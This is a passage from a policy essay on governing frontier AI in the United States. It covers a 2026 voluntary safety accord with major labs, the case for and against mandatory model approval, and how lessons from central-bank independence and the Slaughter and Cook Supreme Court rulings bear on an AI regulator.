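The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is much weaker than any of these plans. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to put in place. In December the companies agreed on dates for these layers, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

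| Promise | Who does the checking | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking other systems | The company | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that confirms the controls work | The company's staff | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent assessment of the controls | An outside auditor that the company hires | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
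| A board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | The company's independent directors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model that its auditor considers unsafe. Because each company hires its own auditor, the accord is closer to the credit-rating arrangement than a FINRA-style body would be.

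The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino. Those meetings could be the beginning of a shared body. For now, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force handles the government's part. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and he and the national cyber director run its working group on the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. It therefore has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

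Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that broke it would break no law. The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes, but the accord gives them no penalty to impose. A company might still fear the treatment Anthropic received in June. The accord would then work as another form of de facto licensing, with officials deciding afterwards what counted as a breach. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make audits a legal duty.

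### From voluntary to mandatory

Hassabis's plan and the accord both leave compulsion for later. The accord states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The commitment problem would return when the government had to make the tests compulsory. During the voluntary stage, the prospect of a legal duty gives developers a reason to help build good tests and prepare for them. Once the tests exist, the government already has that help. Making them compulsory would start a fight with the companies and might soon oblige officials to keep an American model off the market. Officials could avoid both by declaring the tests unready, and the developers, who know the tests' flaws best, could supply the reasons. Britain's government promised in 2024 to turn voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and has not done so.

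Still, a voluntary stage could make the later rule easier to sustain by improving the tests. In the earlier numerical example, if tests wrongly fail a quarter of prepared models and wrongly pass a quarter of unprepared ones, a developer prepares only if the chance of reversal is below 25 percent. If both error rates fall to 10 percent, that threshold rises to about 53 percent. The government would have to weigh this gain against Callander's warning that the industry's political power grows during the voluntary stage.

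Congress could reduce the problem by passing both stages at once. The law might make the tests compulsory after 18 months unless Congress voted for a delay. It could also define "effective and robust" in advance. For instance, an outside panel could give the body a mixture of safe models and models with hidden dangerous abilities, and the tests would become compulsory once the body classified nine in ten correctly. Developers could still lobby for a delay, but Congress would have to vote for it publicly.

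Without such a law, a dangerous model failing the tests would be the most convincing proof that they work, and so the best evidence for making them mandatory. But it may also create the strongest opponent of doing so, because the model's developer would then have billions of dollars at stake in keeping the tests voluntary. Developers may all accept a binding rule before the body has failed anyone, because none of them knows who will be the first to lose a release.

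## The case against mandatory approval now

Developers may accept a binding rule most readily before any of them has failed a test, but the government also knows least then about what the rule should be. Several writers therefore oppose mandatory approval for now, though they disagree about what to do instead and whether approval should ever be mandatory. Supporters of commitment want a rule that is hard to undo, but most of these opponents consider that a drawback because the country could be stuck with a bad rule.

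### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now and spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparing to regulate. They reason that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, but that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. They also argue that the systems' military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build.

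Developers would report to the government on their safety tests and security, and outside auditors would check their work. The law would protect employees who warned officials of a danger. Congress would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, a permanent legal basis and more money. Winter and Bullock think these measures would hardly slow innovation. They estimate that under Biden's unfinished reporting rule, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months.

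Winter and Bullock oppose drug-style licensing because governments are bad at predicting technology and regulatory regimes are "stickier" than people expect. Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but changing the bill's threshold would still have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would instead let a regulator define frontier models, so they do not object to all legal powers.

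Winter and Bullock also don't want to wait until the danger is obvious, since an unprepared government might then regulate harshly and badly. Bullock (2026) adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a competent regulator. Critics reply that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected politicians to prevent this. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list, partly because of how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic.

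### Incumbents and political favour

Adam Thierer and other market liberals distrust licensing more generally. They favour "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without asking permission and the government enforces existing law. In December 2023 Thierer argued on the Technology Liberation Front blog that rules for each sector were better than a general licence for AI. An earlier post there compared advance permission for algorithms to occupational licensing for coders.

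Economists often criticise occupational licences because people already in a trade can use them to keep newcomers out. Market liberals expect approval to favour incumbents in the same way, since a large laboratory can afford a long application and a small one may run out of money. Thomas replied that few newcomers can afford to train a frontier model anyway. That argument weakens as training gets cheaper, because a threshold low enough to catch dangerous models will then also catch smaller companies.

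Critics also worry that officials could abuse approval power for political ends. After the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, Thierer told Politico, in remarks the R Street Institute republished, that "politically unfavored actors" should not have to withdraw models on a Friday afternoon to satisfy people in an administration. The department acted without an approval statute, so the episode is stronger evidence against unlimited discretion than against approval under published rules. A statute could still give a hostile official one more way to obstruct a company.

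### Can anyone regulate the frontier?

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within a country but doubts that they can control the development of more capable models. He argues that inspectors would find a training run harder to detect than a uranium enrichment plant, because training on rented computers looks like weather forecasting. Countries also tend to abandon agreements that become expensive to keep, as many did with limits on greenhouse gases, and giving up AI would weaken them militarily as well as economically. AI also benefits so many people, from cancer doctors to farmers, that he considers political support for restraint "probably unsustainable".

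This argument in effect implies that governments will back down from any serious control. It is more convincing about a halt to development than about a check before release, which usually delays a model rather than forbidding it. Drug approval also delays products that patients and doctors want, and the FDA has kept its power to refuse them since 1938.

Koonin also doubts that a government can keep control of its own AI companies. Banks submit to supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI laboratory could move abroad or publish its model. He doesn't estimate how easily a laboratory could move. Anthropic took two models offline after one letter, which suggests that American officials have considerable power over the companies now at the frontier, though perhaps not over foreign ones.

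Instead of approval, Koonin would require laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and to open those records to a government body. He sees merit in giving examiners the power to demand fixes before a problem becomes a crisis. An examiner who could demand fixes before release would have much of an approver's power. Koonin does not discuss whether a rule should be easy to reverse, but if approval slowed only the developers who complied, as he expects, it would do more damage the longer it lasted.

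### Audits in place of licensing

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also describes the June executive order as de facto licensing. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he accepts that the catastrophic risks are real but objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a laboratory had to do to get a model cleared.

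Delay is expensive because laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies" the government allows. He predicted that the approach would break the industry within three to six months, but officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, so the prediction was never tested. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though he wrote that the views were his own.

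He would regulate the laboratories rather than each model, an idea he developed earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). A federal law would require each laboratory to publish a safety framework. Private auditors would check whether the laboratory followed its framework and examine how it controls the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants. Illinois already requires outside audits of frontier laboratories, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*.

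This avoids the problem of choosing a compute threshold for models, but a laboratory could write itself an easy framework and pass every audit. Readers of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, called the arrangement circular, and one noted that Ball concedes the point and expects frameworks to converge as laboratories gain experience. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article that supports independent verification, calls for something closer to a crash test of the model itself. According to Coin Insider, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who backed the state disclosure laws in 2025, argued in June 2026 that transparency alone was no longer enough to match the risks.

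Ball's deeper objection to approval is that a flawed system may last. He told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He also thinks a democratic government is meant to react to what the public wants rather than act ahead of it.

### The value of waiting

An example can show when waiting makes sense. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from these writers. Suppose the right approval rule is worth 10 to society, a wrong one −5 and no rule 0. A government that acts now chooses the right rule 60 percent of the time, while one that waits learns more and chooses it 90 percent of the time.

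- Acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, but only if the government can still pass a law.

If the industry has become strong enough to block any law, waiting is worth nothing. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of still being able to legislate is above 4/8.5, or about 47 percent.

Some evidence supports the assumption that early rules will often be wrong. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator, no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. The Institute for Security and Technology found that a framework OpenAI had proposed depended on earlier steps that the proposal did not mention.

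People who accept all of this can still disagree about how fast the political opportunity to pass a law is shrinking. If there is a 25 percent chance each year of losing that opportunity for good, a two-year wait (worth about 4.8) is better than acting now, but a three-year wait (worth about 3.6) is not.

Nobody has measured this rate, but Callander's race between policymakers and a growing industry suggests that it may be high. Winter and Bullock argue against blocking state AI laws before a federal one exists, noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. That slowness is also evidence for a high rate, because it makes it risky to count on Congress to pass an approval law later.

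But legislating can also become politically easier. One alarming model led the White House to move towards reviewing AI within weeks, and disasters led Congress to strengthen drug approval in 1938 and 1962. However, a legislature acting in a crisis may choose badly. If waiting for a crisis raised the chance of a right rule only to 70 percent, waiting would be worth at most 5.5, and the chance of being able to legislate would have to exceed 73 percent to justify waiting.

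The example also shows why irreversibility divides the two sides. It assumes that a wrong rule stays in place. If Congress could repeal wrong rules without any loss, acting now would be worth 6 instead of 4 and waiting 9 instead of 8.5, so waiting would be better only if the chance of legislating later exceeded about 67 percent. But if easy repeal also let developers get half of the right rules repealed, acting now would be worth only 3. Temporary laws are one attempt to remove wrong rules without losing right ones.

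### How governments learn about harm

Waiting has value only if the government learns something in the meantime. Economists disagree about whether the government would learn more by holding AI back or by letting people use it.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may prove harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

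In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and the harm would take an average of 20 years to appear. Half the industries using it could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years at 3.8 percent.

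Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress calls for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. A short delay also sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress calls for faster adoption instead. The long timescales in their model depend on assumptions about damage that nobody can yet check, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution.

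Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman would ideally tax its use at a different rate in each industry. If that is impractical, the government can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. This is closer to the sector-by-sector rules Thierer prefers than to approval of a whole model, although Thierer wants such rules to speed up adoption.

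Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, regardless of how many use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms appear only through use and are easier to notice when use is wider.

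Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each of two periods AI brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a net loss of 200 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 35 percent, so if nothing is learned from use, the expected loss is 5 per period. Full use in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and half use has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. If no harm appears, everyone uses the technology in the second period.

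| Use in the first period | Total value if people can stop using it | Total value if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 27.5 | 10 |
| Full | 60 | −10 |

When people can stop using the technology, the government should allow full use despite the expected loss at first, because it will learn whether to continue. When they cannot stop, a limited trial is better than full use or none. Gans finds more generally that learning by doing favours faster adoption if adoption is reversible. If it is irreversible, an optimistic government should slow down, while a pessimistic one may want to allow some use to learn from it.

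*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, explains that misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses are hard to study without real use. Gans's argument against holding a model back is fairly strong for harms like these. It is weaker for hacking or help with biological weapons, which testers can partly measure before release. A limited release to trusted partners, like the one for GPT-5.6, is similar to half use that people can stop. Publishing a model for anyone to download belongs in the last column.

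In a later paper, Gans finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage AI's risks well.

### Irreversible harm and fragile capacity

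The waiting example leaves out any harm that occurs during the wait. If a rule in force now would prevent expected harm worth 1 in that time, waiting is better only when the chance of legislating later exceeds 59 percent. If that harm is worth 4.5 or more, waiting is never better. People who fear that a model could help cause a pandemic will estimate that harm to be large.

Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. These are good arguments against a ban on development, but weaker ones against a review lasting a few weeks, which would delay such benefits only briefly.

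A government that builds capacity without legal power may also lose the capacity. A light measure may provoke little opposition, but that does not give anyone a strong reason to defend it. Biden's reporting rule was about as light as a rule can be, and Winter and Bullock report that no AI company objected to its basic idea in the official consultation. It still did not survive after Trump revoked the order behind it. CAISI has also been vulnerable. It has about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart, and SmarterX reports that a leader hired to run it lost the job within days.

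Legislators could keep the option open by passing the law now but making approval compulsory only once a model meets a capability trigger. Winter and Bullock suggest similar "if-then commitments", though not for approval itself. The government would gain the legal power before the industry grew stronger, and would have more time to develop the tests. But an official would still have to declare that a model had met the trigger, probably while its developer was waiting to release it.

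## Does an independent body withstand political pressure?

A trigger for compulsory approval works only if the official who must declare that a model has met it will do so under political pressure. Economists usually recommend delegating such decisions to an independent body. Governments have tried this most often with central banks, so most of the evidence on whether it works comes from them.

### Independence in law and in practice

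*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 mostly rich countries, using inflation data from 1955 to 1988 (charted in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*). Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence seemed to bring stable prices with almost no economic downside.

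Rich countries are a favourable place to test a legal protection because their officials generally obey the law. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989, including 51 developing ones. It scored each central bank's charter from 0 to 1 on 16 features, such as who can dismiss the governor, who wins a dispute over policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. It also counted how often the governor actually changed.

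| Country in the 1980s | Legal independence (0 to 1) | Changes of governor per year | Average yearly inflation (log percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Greece | 0.55 | 0.20 | 18 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143 |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.00 | 32 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

The logarithmic scale makes very high inflation look lower than it was. Argentina's figure corresponds to more than 300 percent a year.

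A central bank's legal independence was almost unrelated to how often its governor was replaced. Argentina's central bank governor had a legal term of four years, but by tradition offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about a year on average.

In industrial countries, stronger central bank charters were associated with lower inflation. The estimates imply that money would lose about 3 percentage points less of its value each year in a country with West Germany's charter score than in one with Norway's score of 0.17. In developing countries, the charter made no detectable difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors were replaced more often. The estimates predict that if a developing country with 11 percent inflation went from replacing its governor every five years to every 20 months, its inflation would rise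 to about 27 percent.

Cukierman and colleagues suggest that a central bank's independence suffers seriously when its governors serve less than four or five years, because most governments can then choose their own governor. Long tenure is weaker evidence of independence, since an obedient governor may also keep the job for decades. Iceland had the lowest turnover of governors of any industrial country but also the highest inflation.

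They found that in industrial countries, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the benefit of a strong charter. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, settling disputes and defining the central bank's goals added nothing significant. Specifically banning what politicians could ask for seems to have helped more than protecting the governor. The equivalent for AI would be a law that bars anyone, including the head of the agency, from approving a model that has skipped or failed a required test.

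These are correlations, and the cause may run both ways. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted high turnover in the next, and vice versa. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that such studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation. For instance, a public that hates inflation may demand both stable prices and an independent bank.

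### Where reform works

In *When Does Policy Reform Work*, Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008) asked why central bank independence helps in some countries and not in others. They expected it to achieve little where politicians face few constraints, because those politicians can ignore it. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the inflation that followed. They also expected little effect where constraints are already strong, because policy there is rarely very bad before the reform. British inflation, for example, was already low when the Bank of England gained its independence.

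The data broadly fit this pattern. Inflation fell after reform mainly in countries with intermediate constraints. The difference between these countries and those with strong constraints was statistically significant, but the difference from those with weak constraints generally was not. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof that reform lowered inflation, partly because many countries reformed their central banks as part of a wider campaign against inflation.

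Central bank reform had little effect in countries with strong checks on politicians because inflation there was already under control. The United States has such checks, but no one can say that the release of AI models is already under control, so this finding doesn't imply that an independent AI regulator would add little there.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool turn to another. In the 1970s, Colombia's President Misael Pastrana won support by having the central bank give firms easy credit. President Ernesto Samper needed support just as badly in the 1990s, after a scandal over drug money, but the bank had become independent, so he raised public sector wages and military spending instead.

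A president who couldn't influence an AI regulator would have similar ways around it. He might exempt models that the military buys, or use export controls against a developer that the regulator had approved. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed how much officials can do with powers granted by other laws. An approval statute would therefore have to limit those powers too, at least for models already under review.

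### Pressure without dismissal

Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* presents a newer index covering 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. It shows that reforms over the past five decades have generally made central banks more independent in law. Politicians have continued to pressure them despite these reforms.

In 2021, the economist Carola Binder used country reports from 2010 to 2018 to measure political pressure on 118 central banks. In an average year, about a tenth of the banks reportedly came under pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with strong legal protection were pressured too. Since the reports include only pressure that outsiders noticed, the true figure is probably higher.

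Thomas Drechsel estimated the effects of political pressure on the Federal Reserve using records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon, who wanted looser monetary policy before the 1972 election, had 160 contacts, while Bill Clinton had 6. By Drechsel's estimate, half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by more than 5 percent without raising output. The estimate depends heavily on one president and one Federal Reserve chairman, Arthur Burns. Still, Nixon got the policy he wanted without changing the law or dismissing Burns.

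### McCallum's objection

In 1995 the economist Bennett McCallum made the more basic criticism that delegation moves the commitment problem without removing it. He was responding to a proposal to reward or penalise central bankers according to the inflation rate. The government would have to enforce that contract, and a government tempted to inflate would also be tempted not to enforce it. Similarly, ministers who would rather approve a finished model than refuse it would also be tempted to replace an independent AI regulator, cut its budget or rewrite its powers.

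Cukierman and colleagues open their paper with a children's story that makes much the same point. Frog puts cookies in a box, ties it with string and places it on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, but Toad points out that they can climb the ladder.

McCallum is right that no arrangement removes the temptation to renege, but undoing the delegation takes time and effort, and Rogoff's argument requires only that it be slow. The turnover figures suggest that politicians could replace a central bank governor with almost no difficulty in Argentina, but that doing so was much harder in West Germany.

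### From interest rates to AI models

Anyone can judge a central bank by comparing the published monthly inflation figures with its target, but an AI regulator would have no comparable measure. A central bank that gives in to politicians is therefore usually found out within a few years, and one that resists them can point to its record.

Catastrophic risk has no such measure. Suppose a good AI regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and a lax one lets it reach 3 percent. An observer who at first gives each kind even odds, then sees ten years without a catastrophe, should raise the probability that the regulator is good from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. A minister could then claim that the refusals had been unnecessary, and the regulator would have little evidence to rebut the claim.

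The regulator could publish other figures, such as how often its staff reproduce a developer's test results, how often serious flaws appear after approval, and how many near misses developers report. These would reveal if the regulator had stopped doing its work, but not whether its standard was too strict or too lenient, which is what ministers and developers would argue about.

Refusing to approve an AI model also provokes more concentrated opposition than setting an interest rate. The refusal falls on one company, which has billions of dollars at stake and knows whom to blame, while an interest rate applies to everyone and the people who dislike it are spread across the economy. Central banks have allies in the financial sector too, as Adam Posen has argued, and it is unclear who would support an AI regulator in the same way.

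Regulators of electricity, water and telephone companies are in some ways a closer comparison, because they too make decisions about a few large firms. Paul Levine, Jon Stern and Francesc Trillas compared them with central banks in 2005. A utility has to build its network before it can earn anything from it. Once it has built the network, the government is tempted to force prices down to please voters, and a company that expects this will invest too little. The counterpart of Rogoff's strict banker is therefore a regulator who cares more about the company's profits than the government does.

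An AI regulator may be tempted to give in to a developer or to keep raising its requirements. Appointing someone stricter than ministers reduces the first risk but increases the second, and appointing someone friendlier to industry does the opposite. Choosing a regulator for their leanings is therefore less useful here than it is for controlling inflation or electricity prices, and limits on waiving or adding tests during a review matter more.

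### Slaughter and Cook

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court made it much easier to dismiss a regulator. It decided two cases on removal protection, the legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes such as misconduct.

| | *Trump v. Slaughter* | *Trump v. Cook* |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve |
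| The president's reason | Her service did not fit his administration's priorities | She may have made false statements on mortgage documents |
| Vote | 6–3 | 5–4 |
| Result | The president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will | Cook stays in office while her lawsuit continues |

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress had allowed the president to remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Many later independent agencies relied on that precedent. The Court overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president can answer for how his subordinates use it only if he can dismiss them.

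Roberts identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing in federal court. An AI licensing body would need at least the first two. In *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), DLA Piper interprets the decision as letting the president remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The same would very probably apply to an AI licensing commission and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which would supervise the proposed private AI standards body. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the SEC in her dissent among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset.

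Cook was the first governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history whom a president had tried to dismiss. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts and four other Supreme Court justices held that her removal protection was constitutional. They also held that courts may review whether the president had cause, that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", and that a governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to respond. They did not decide whether Cook had committed mortgage fraud, and the president may try again to dismiss her if he follows the procedure.

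Roberts justified the different treatment by citing history. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791, and a later one chartered another in 1816. Both banks influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. His opinion also describes an early case of the problem Kydland and Prescott later analysed. Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless, so it decided to "tie its own hands" by placing the power elsewhere.

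The opinion includes the economic argument for independence, but the legal exception depends on historical precedent. Supporters of an AI regulator might show that its promises would lack credibility without independence and still lose, because nothing like a licensing body for software existed in 1791. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents when they judge other agencies.

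Congress can't avoid this by putting the Federal Reserve in charge of AI. The Supreme Court warned in a footnote that its ruling does not suggest Congress could give the Fed additional regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

The exception also has critics on the Court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in *Cook*, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. If a later Court rejected the distinction, it could either end the exception or extend it to other agencies.

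### What the rulings leave open

The Supreme Court accepted that some bodies have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature". Congress could probably protect a panel's members from removal if the panel tested models, reported to Congress and published its findings, as long as someone else made the binding decision. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) likewise notes that agencies with more limited functions may get a different analysis. Such a panel could not block a release, but an official who approved a model against its advice would have to do so in public.

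The justices also left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court. Such a tribunal for AI might hear appeals from developers whose models the agency had refused to approve. The tribunal probably could not make the original decision as well, because Roberts treated an agency's rulings in its own cases as executive.

Earlier rulings let Congress protect some officials below the head of an agency from removal, and a chief AI examiner might have qualified. But Roberts did not say whether those rulings survive. *A President Unbound*, a critical article in the California Law Review, argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled other precedents besides *Humphrey's Executor*.

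Congress should also expect a court to strike down any removal protection it gives an AI commission, and plan for it. Courts usually delete the unlawful clause and keep the rest of the statute, which would leave the commission's powers with people the president can dismiss. Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether Congress would have created some agencies if the president could dismiss their leaders. An AI statute could settle this by stating which powers continue if the protection is struck down. But if it cancelled all of them, every opponent of approval would have a reason to sue.

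### Protection without tenure

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress can still require the Senate to confirm commissioners, set a quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part), require more than a bare majority for a decision, and prescribe procedures. The service warns that such rules may make an agency slow or unable to act.

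That drawback could be useful for approval. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the commission approved it, so a president could not get a refused model approved just by dismissing the commissioners. He would also need the Senate to confirm enough replacements for a quorum. The SAFE AI Act has the opposite default, so every model would go through if the office were empty. The default rule may therefore protect a refusal more than the commissioners' tenure does.

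In the earlier example, a release was worth 8 to the developer and safety preparation cost it 3. If replacing the commissioners took long enough to halve the value of an unprepared model to 4, the developer would do better to prepare and earn 5, even if the president were certain to win approval for the unprepared model eventually. Frontier models lose their commercial lead within months, so a confirmation fight could plausibly reduce a model's value that much. But a president who disliked a developer could also empty the commission to keep its models off the market. The law might therefore need to let a court order approval of a model that had passed every listed test, or provide some other fallback.

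Fixed terms protect officials less than they used to. As Roberts explained in *Cook*, a term's end date only limits how long an official can serve, unless the official is also protected from removal. With long, overlapping terms, a new president still has to dismiss people openly instead of waiting for vacancies.

A regulator with its own income doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year, but that income does not protect it from its leadership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, and in February 2025 President Trump's acting director declined to request the next payment.

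Expert panels have a similar weakness. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the US government on vaccines. An agency head could not dismiss the AI testing panel's members if Congress set up the panel to advise Congress, gave it its own staff, and had congressional leaders appoint its members.

Published reasons matter most when a court can check them. American judges can set aside a decision if the agency ignored the evidence or gave a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation did not match the record. A new AI commissioner who reversed the staff's findings would have to give reasons that could survive similar review. Court review protects developers from unjustified refusals better than it protects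 the public from unjustified approvals. A refused developer can easily show harm, but someone who fears a future catastrophe may not have the right to sue.

### Outside the federal government

*Slaughter* concerns the US president's powers, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own regulators if its constitution allows it. California could in principle create an independent AI agency, but Wiener dropped the one he had planned in SB 1047, and Congress might override state law.

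European Union law requires every member country to have an independent data protection authority whose members can be dismissed only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify. Courts enforce this protection, but slowly. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's term early, at the close of 2011. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this was unlawful, but he did not return to the job. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, is part of the European Commission and has no comparable protection.

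A later British Parliament can undo any protection for a regulator by a simple majority. Informal pressure may be enough even without a change in the law. In January 2025 the chair of Britain's competition authority, Marcus Bokkerink, stepped down after ministers decided he was not focused enough on economic growth. The government replaced him with an interim chair who had previously headed Amazon's British business.

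### The bank-capital rule

The Federal Reserve also regulates banks, so monetary policy and bank regulation can be compared within one institution. The same governors, with the same removal protection, decide on both interest rates and bank rules.

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs a bank's losses first. Banks ran television advertisements against the plan and prepared to sue, and members of Congress from both parties criticised it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the governor in charge of bank supervision, outlined a version that would raise requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, about half the original figure. The agencies never formally issued it.

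After Trump's election, Barr gave up the supervision post, saying a dispute over it could distract the Federal Reserve. He stayed on as a governor. His successor, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal, and in November 2025 the regulators finished loosening a related limit on how much banks can borrow.

Some of this was a reasonable correction, because the banks' comments identified real costs that the agencies had not fully considered. But the proposal also faced an organised industry that could sue, advertise and lobby. Over much of the same period, the Federal Reserve resisted loud demands from the president for lower interest rates, holding them steady from January to September 2025. The Fed's protection from removal applied to both decisions, so it can't explain why the Fed held firm on interest rates but retreated on the proposal.

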